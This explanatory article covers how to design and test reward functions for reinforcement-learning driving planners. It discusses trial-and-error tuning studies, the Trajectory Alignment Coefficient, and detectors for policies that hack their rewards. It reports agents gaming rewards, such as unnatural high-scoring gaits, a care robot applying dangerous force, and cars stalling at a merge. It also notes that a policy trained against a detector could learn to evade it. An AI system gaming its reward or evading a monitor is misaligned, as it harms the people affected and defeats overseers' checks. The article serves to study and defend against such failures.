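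*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* found this pattern in vision-language tasks other than driving. In several of its settings, answers whose reward had risen during training were more likely than average to fail an independent check. Corrections learned from preferences can also lose their effect with longer training, as happened to the repaired reward of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in the insulin task.

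One defence is to keep collecting human judgements as the planner changes. In *REvolve*, people watch the driving that each new reward produces, so they can reject a reward that a policy has visibly exploited. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, trained their reward model on paths collected before the planners were trained with it.

Fresh judgements can still miss rare failures. Hazra and colleagues had ten people assess 20 pairs of clips each in every generation. That makes 400 clips, or 25 per policy if they were spread evenly over 16 policies. If a policy crashed in 1% of clips, there would be a 78% chance that none of its 25 clips showed a crash.

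## Testing a reward function before and after training

In the study by Hazra and colleagues, people judged rewards by watching the trained policies. Most engineers check hand-written rewards in a similar way. They train a planner on the reward, watch the planner drive, and adjust the reward until they like the result. Eight of the research teams that Knox and colleagues contacted described how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

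Knox and colleagues object to this partly on principle, because a reward function defines the problem and designers shouldn't change the problem to suit one way of solving it. They also warn that, in practice, a reward tuned with one algorithm and a short training run may work badly with another algorithm or a longer run. Roach's reward did better than a simpler one with small mini-batches and far worse with large ones. Tuning also biases comparisons between algorithms, since the reward favours the one the designers used while tuning.

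They accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may tune a shaping reward if they keep it separate from the true one. They may also change the true reward if watching the planner has changed their minds about what good driving is. Trial and error probably also helps designers notice the most blatant loopholes and remove them before publication.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how trial and error affects reward functions. Of 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people from four American universities design one. All 30 had studied or worked with reinforcement learning. More than half were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates.

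The task was a small puzzle in which researchers can check every answer. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

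Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of the agent being hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, matches the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one participant chose a more complicated reward.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each participant's reward and checked how well that policy did the real task. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners, so more than half of the participants had misstated the task.

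One participant gave a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. When the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and go hungry, which earns about 0.5 a step. An agent that sets out for the food has a 39% chance of arriving without becoming thirsty. If it does, it can eat for about ten steps and gain about 5 over staying, but it then loses about 5 by walking back thirsty for nine steps. Otherwise, it becomes thirsty before it can eat and only loses reward. The participant remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water.

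Most participants (83%) rated how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The driving reward that led planners to wait at green lights had a similar flaw, because it gave the maximum score for every step spent at a red light.

To test for overfitting, the researchers retrained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one algorithm. One person discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with an algorithm called DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. This criterion for overfitting is easy to meet, because a reward that does well with two algorithms still counts as overfitted if a discarded one clearly beats it with the third.

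Booth and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a larger experiment without participants. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards with Q-learning and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the real task. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each update moves the agent's estimates) and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation between two such rankings never exceeded 0.12. One reward scored about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. Chance differences between training runs probably lower these correlations somewhat, because each score averages only ten runs.

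In a comparison of four algorithms on 107 rewards, the highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25, for PPO and A2C. The reward that simply stated the task was the best for both of them. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to use as a setting of the training algorithm.

### What iteration can improve

Repeated revision can produce rewards that a designer would not have written on the first attempt. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares *Eureka* and other methods in which a language model writes and revises the rewards.

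Researchers tested 30 design choices on simulated robot tasks, and only four clearly helped. These were ranking rewards by task success, summarising the feedback, showing the model a short history of earlier attempts, and keeping the policy from the point in training when its reward peaked. A search over 24 configurations then produced two methods that outperformed six published ones across 21 tasks. Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjusted weights.

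High scores did not always reflect good behaviour. Nine of 67 simulated humanoids earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's arm but at one point pressed with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the videos, and both were co-authors, but a force that large is clearly unsafe regardless of their ratings. Iteration improves results on whatever measure the designer uses to choose between candidates, so that measure needs testing as well.

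### Before training: compare rankings

The cheapest test requires no training. The designer collects some drives, asks people to rank them, and checks whether the reward function ranks them the same way. The crash-versus-idle test does this with two drives. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, works with any number:

coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √[(P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)]

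P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

The paper's example has three drives and a gamble between two of them:

| Option | Return | Rank by reward | Rank by person |
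|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely to the destination | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of a safe drive, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on the other, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. If the crash returned −100 instead, the gamble would be worth −1 on average and the coefficient would rise to 1.

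Every pair counts equally, so the coefficient doesn't show how serious a disagreement is. Suppose another reward gives 12 for staying parked, 10 for a safe drive and −200 for a crash. It also gets one pair wrong and scores 0.67, but a planner that maximised it would never move.

Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if all the drives have the same starting conditions. The proof covers drives that never end, so for drives that do, the designer also has to set the final potential to 0, as described earlier.

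### Does the coefficient help designers?

In the 2025 paper's user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water task, with access to an "expert" ranking of 12 runs. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's measure of success, so the coefficient was based on better information than most designers have. The study also didn't count the time needed to produce a ranking.

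*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert. All the practitioners could see the return their weights gave to each landing in 15 pairs, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time when they had not.

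The groups were very small. The second group's average and standard error match one perfect result and four complete failures, so one more success in that group would have halved the gap. Participants with the coefficient found the work easier but still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, they labelled the faster of two laps as better and used the method to set the reward's weight on progress. Cars trained with the resulting reward averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, against 277.7 with a reward fitted by the usual Bradley-Terry method. Labels that the reward badly contradicts have a large effect on Bradley-Terry fitting but very little on fitting with the smoothed coefficient. This smaller effect helps when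 those labels are mistakes, but it would do harm if they recorded a rare danger that the reward's terms didn't cover.

A high coefficient also doesn't guarantee a good planner. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to filter out poor rewards before training. It notes that nobody has proved that better-aligned rewards produce agents people prefer, and concludes that the filter probably did little in its experiments because the filter had too few comparisons. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) relies on the coefficient because training policies in its environments takes a lot of resources, but says it focuses on aligned rewards, not on whether they can train a policy.

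If every drive is careful, the ranking can't show how the reward treats a car that mounts the pavement. The 2025 paper suggests using agents partly trained on different rewards to get more variety. It found that 12 runs gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200, but that was on a four-by-four grid, and roads are far more varied.

### Testing a driving score against people

The same kind of test works on benchmark scores. *DriveCritic* reports that trained human drivers average only 0.90 on EPDMS in NAVSIM's test scenes, largely because they lose points for lane keeping and progress. The lane-keeping check fails any car that stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even if it is passing a stopped vehicle.

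The researchers collected pairs in which one path kept to its lane and the other made more progress. In 91.7% of the 663 test pairs, the annotator preferred the path the human driver had taken, whichever it was. Where the paths differed only in progress, the annotator preferred the driver's path 60.4% of the time. A single annotator, the paper's main author, made all these choices, so the results don't measure how much people disagree.

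*DriveJudge* asked people whether short clips of human driving were reasonable in context. EPDMS scored a reasonable clip higher than an unreasonable one about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that first decides which rules apply to the scene scored the reasonable clip higher 79% of the time. The researchers deliberately picked clips in which human drivers scored badly, so EPDMS should do better on ordinary traffic. But a planner also encounters awkward scenes during training, where the score could discourage sensible driving.

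### During training: log the task separately

A rising reward during training shows only that the algorithm is working. Designers also need to record the outcomes they care about, such as arrivals, collisions per kilometre, time spent in the wrong lane and hard braking. At the highway merge, average speed would rise steadily even though the ramp car had stopped getting through, a failure that would be visible in the number of arrivals. If the reward rises while these measures get worse, designers need to re-examine the reward function. Training is the more likely cause if the reward and the other measures all stall together.

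Logs can miss rare failures, just as human judges can. A record of 1,000 trips without a crash is consistent with a crash rate of 0.3% per trip. Videos can also omit information. In the care robot study, an AI judge scored clips whose camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when people looked at the footage.

A logged measure also becomes somewhat less reliable once designers use it to choose which version of a planner to keep. They will tend to pick a version that scored well partly by chance, so for the final test they need scenes they didn't use to make that choice.

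### After training: edit the bad drive

If the trained planner drives badly, the designer can use Knox and colleagues' comparison of the bad drive with a minimally edited one. Zhu and colleagues similarly shifted planned paths into the wrong lane and smoothed out zigzags.

Suppose a planner's reward uses the four terms from NVIDIA's guide, with progress in metres and a time step of 0.1 seconds. In one 20-second clip, the planner pulls out around a stopped bus at 10 metres per second with its view of the road ahead blocked. In another, it weaves along an empty road.

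| Fault | Return as driven | Edit | Return after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the bus blind, 3 m off the reference path for 5 seconds | 200 − 1.5 = 198.5 | waits 6 seconds, then passes | 140 − 1.5 = 138.5 |
| Weaves, 0.2 m off the reference path on average | 200 − 0.4 = 199.6 | drives straight | 200 |

The reward favours passing blind by 60 points, so more training would strengthen the habit. This clip doesn't show the risk, because the pass happened to succeed. But if 2% of such passes ended in a crash, with a 10-point penalty and the loss of all progress in the clip, the average return would fall by only about 4 points, and passing blind would still score higher.

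For the weaving car, the edited drive scores higher, so the reward ranks the two correctly. But the difference is 0.2% of the return, and random variation between trips could easily hide it during training. The designer should therefore check how large the difference is as well as which drive scores higher.

The test works only on faults that someone has noticed. Knox and colleagues warn that subtle loopholes, which lower performance without dominating it, are harder to find by watching. The designer also needs to simulate the edited drive again if other road users would have reacted differently to it. The designer can then add the pair of drives to the set that people rank, and use it to test the next version of the reward before training. Such pairs can also come from He and Dragan's search for misleading scenes.

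### Detecting a policy that has begun to hack

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically. Their detectors need a *trusted policy*, one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best. While the policy under test drives, the detector measures at regular intervals how much the two policies differ in the probabilities they assign to the possible actions. The anomaly score is either the average or the range of these differences over the drive.

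The table gives the chance that a problematic policy receives a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. The average and range columns both use the Hellinger distance as their measure of difference.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
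| Highway merge, speed replaces commute time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector did well on some tasks and poorly on others, so a designer facing a new reward wouldn't know which to trust. On the merging task where policies learned to park on the ramp, the average difference was hardly better than guessing. One possible reason is that this detector compares actions only in the situations that the tested policy reaches. Small differences in action can add up to a very long wait, as with the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues studied.

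The test sets were also small, with 10 to 23 policies each. The 81.0% figure means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. One researcher labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which are the hardest to classify.

This kind of detector measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, so it may also flag a policy that drives much better. Pan and colleagues suggest adding detectors to the training objective to discourage hacking, but warn that a policy optimised against a detector could learn to evade it.

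### Publishing the reward and its history

Other researchers can run most of these tests themselves if they know the whole problem the planner was solving, including the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a trip. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely and found all four in only one, so they had to ask the other teams for the missing details. Without the ending conditions, for example, a reader can't calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked.

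*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a fuller document, the reward report, for any system trained by reinforcement learning. It would complement model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. Designers would start the report before deployment and update it afterwards. The table below lists its six parts on the left and suggested entries for Isele and colleagues' left-turn planner on the right.

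| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | who built the planner, and when and where it runs |
| Optimisation intent | cross quickly without a collision; known problem: pulls in close behind passing cars |
| Institutional interface | other drivers at the junction, and how they can complain |
| Implementation | +1 for crossing, −10 for a collision, −0.01 per 0.2-second step; ends after 100 steps |
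| Evaluation | 99.99% success in simulation |
| System maintenance | test again before use at a wider junction |

Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to list the reward terms and measures they considered and rejected. They expect regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to use the reports, and courts to consult them when deciding whether a company could have foreseen a harm.

A report can include only what its writers thought of and were willing to disclose. The engineer who never considered lava would not have listed it as a risk. The proposed change log is still useful, particularly for rewards designed by trial and error. If it gives a reason for each change, readers can see whether the designers raised a collision penalty because they reconsidered the danger or because the new number suited their algorithm.
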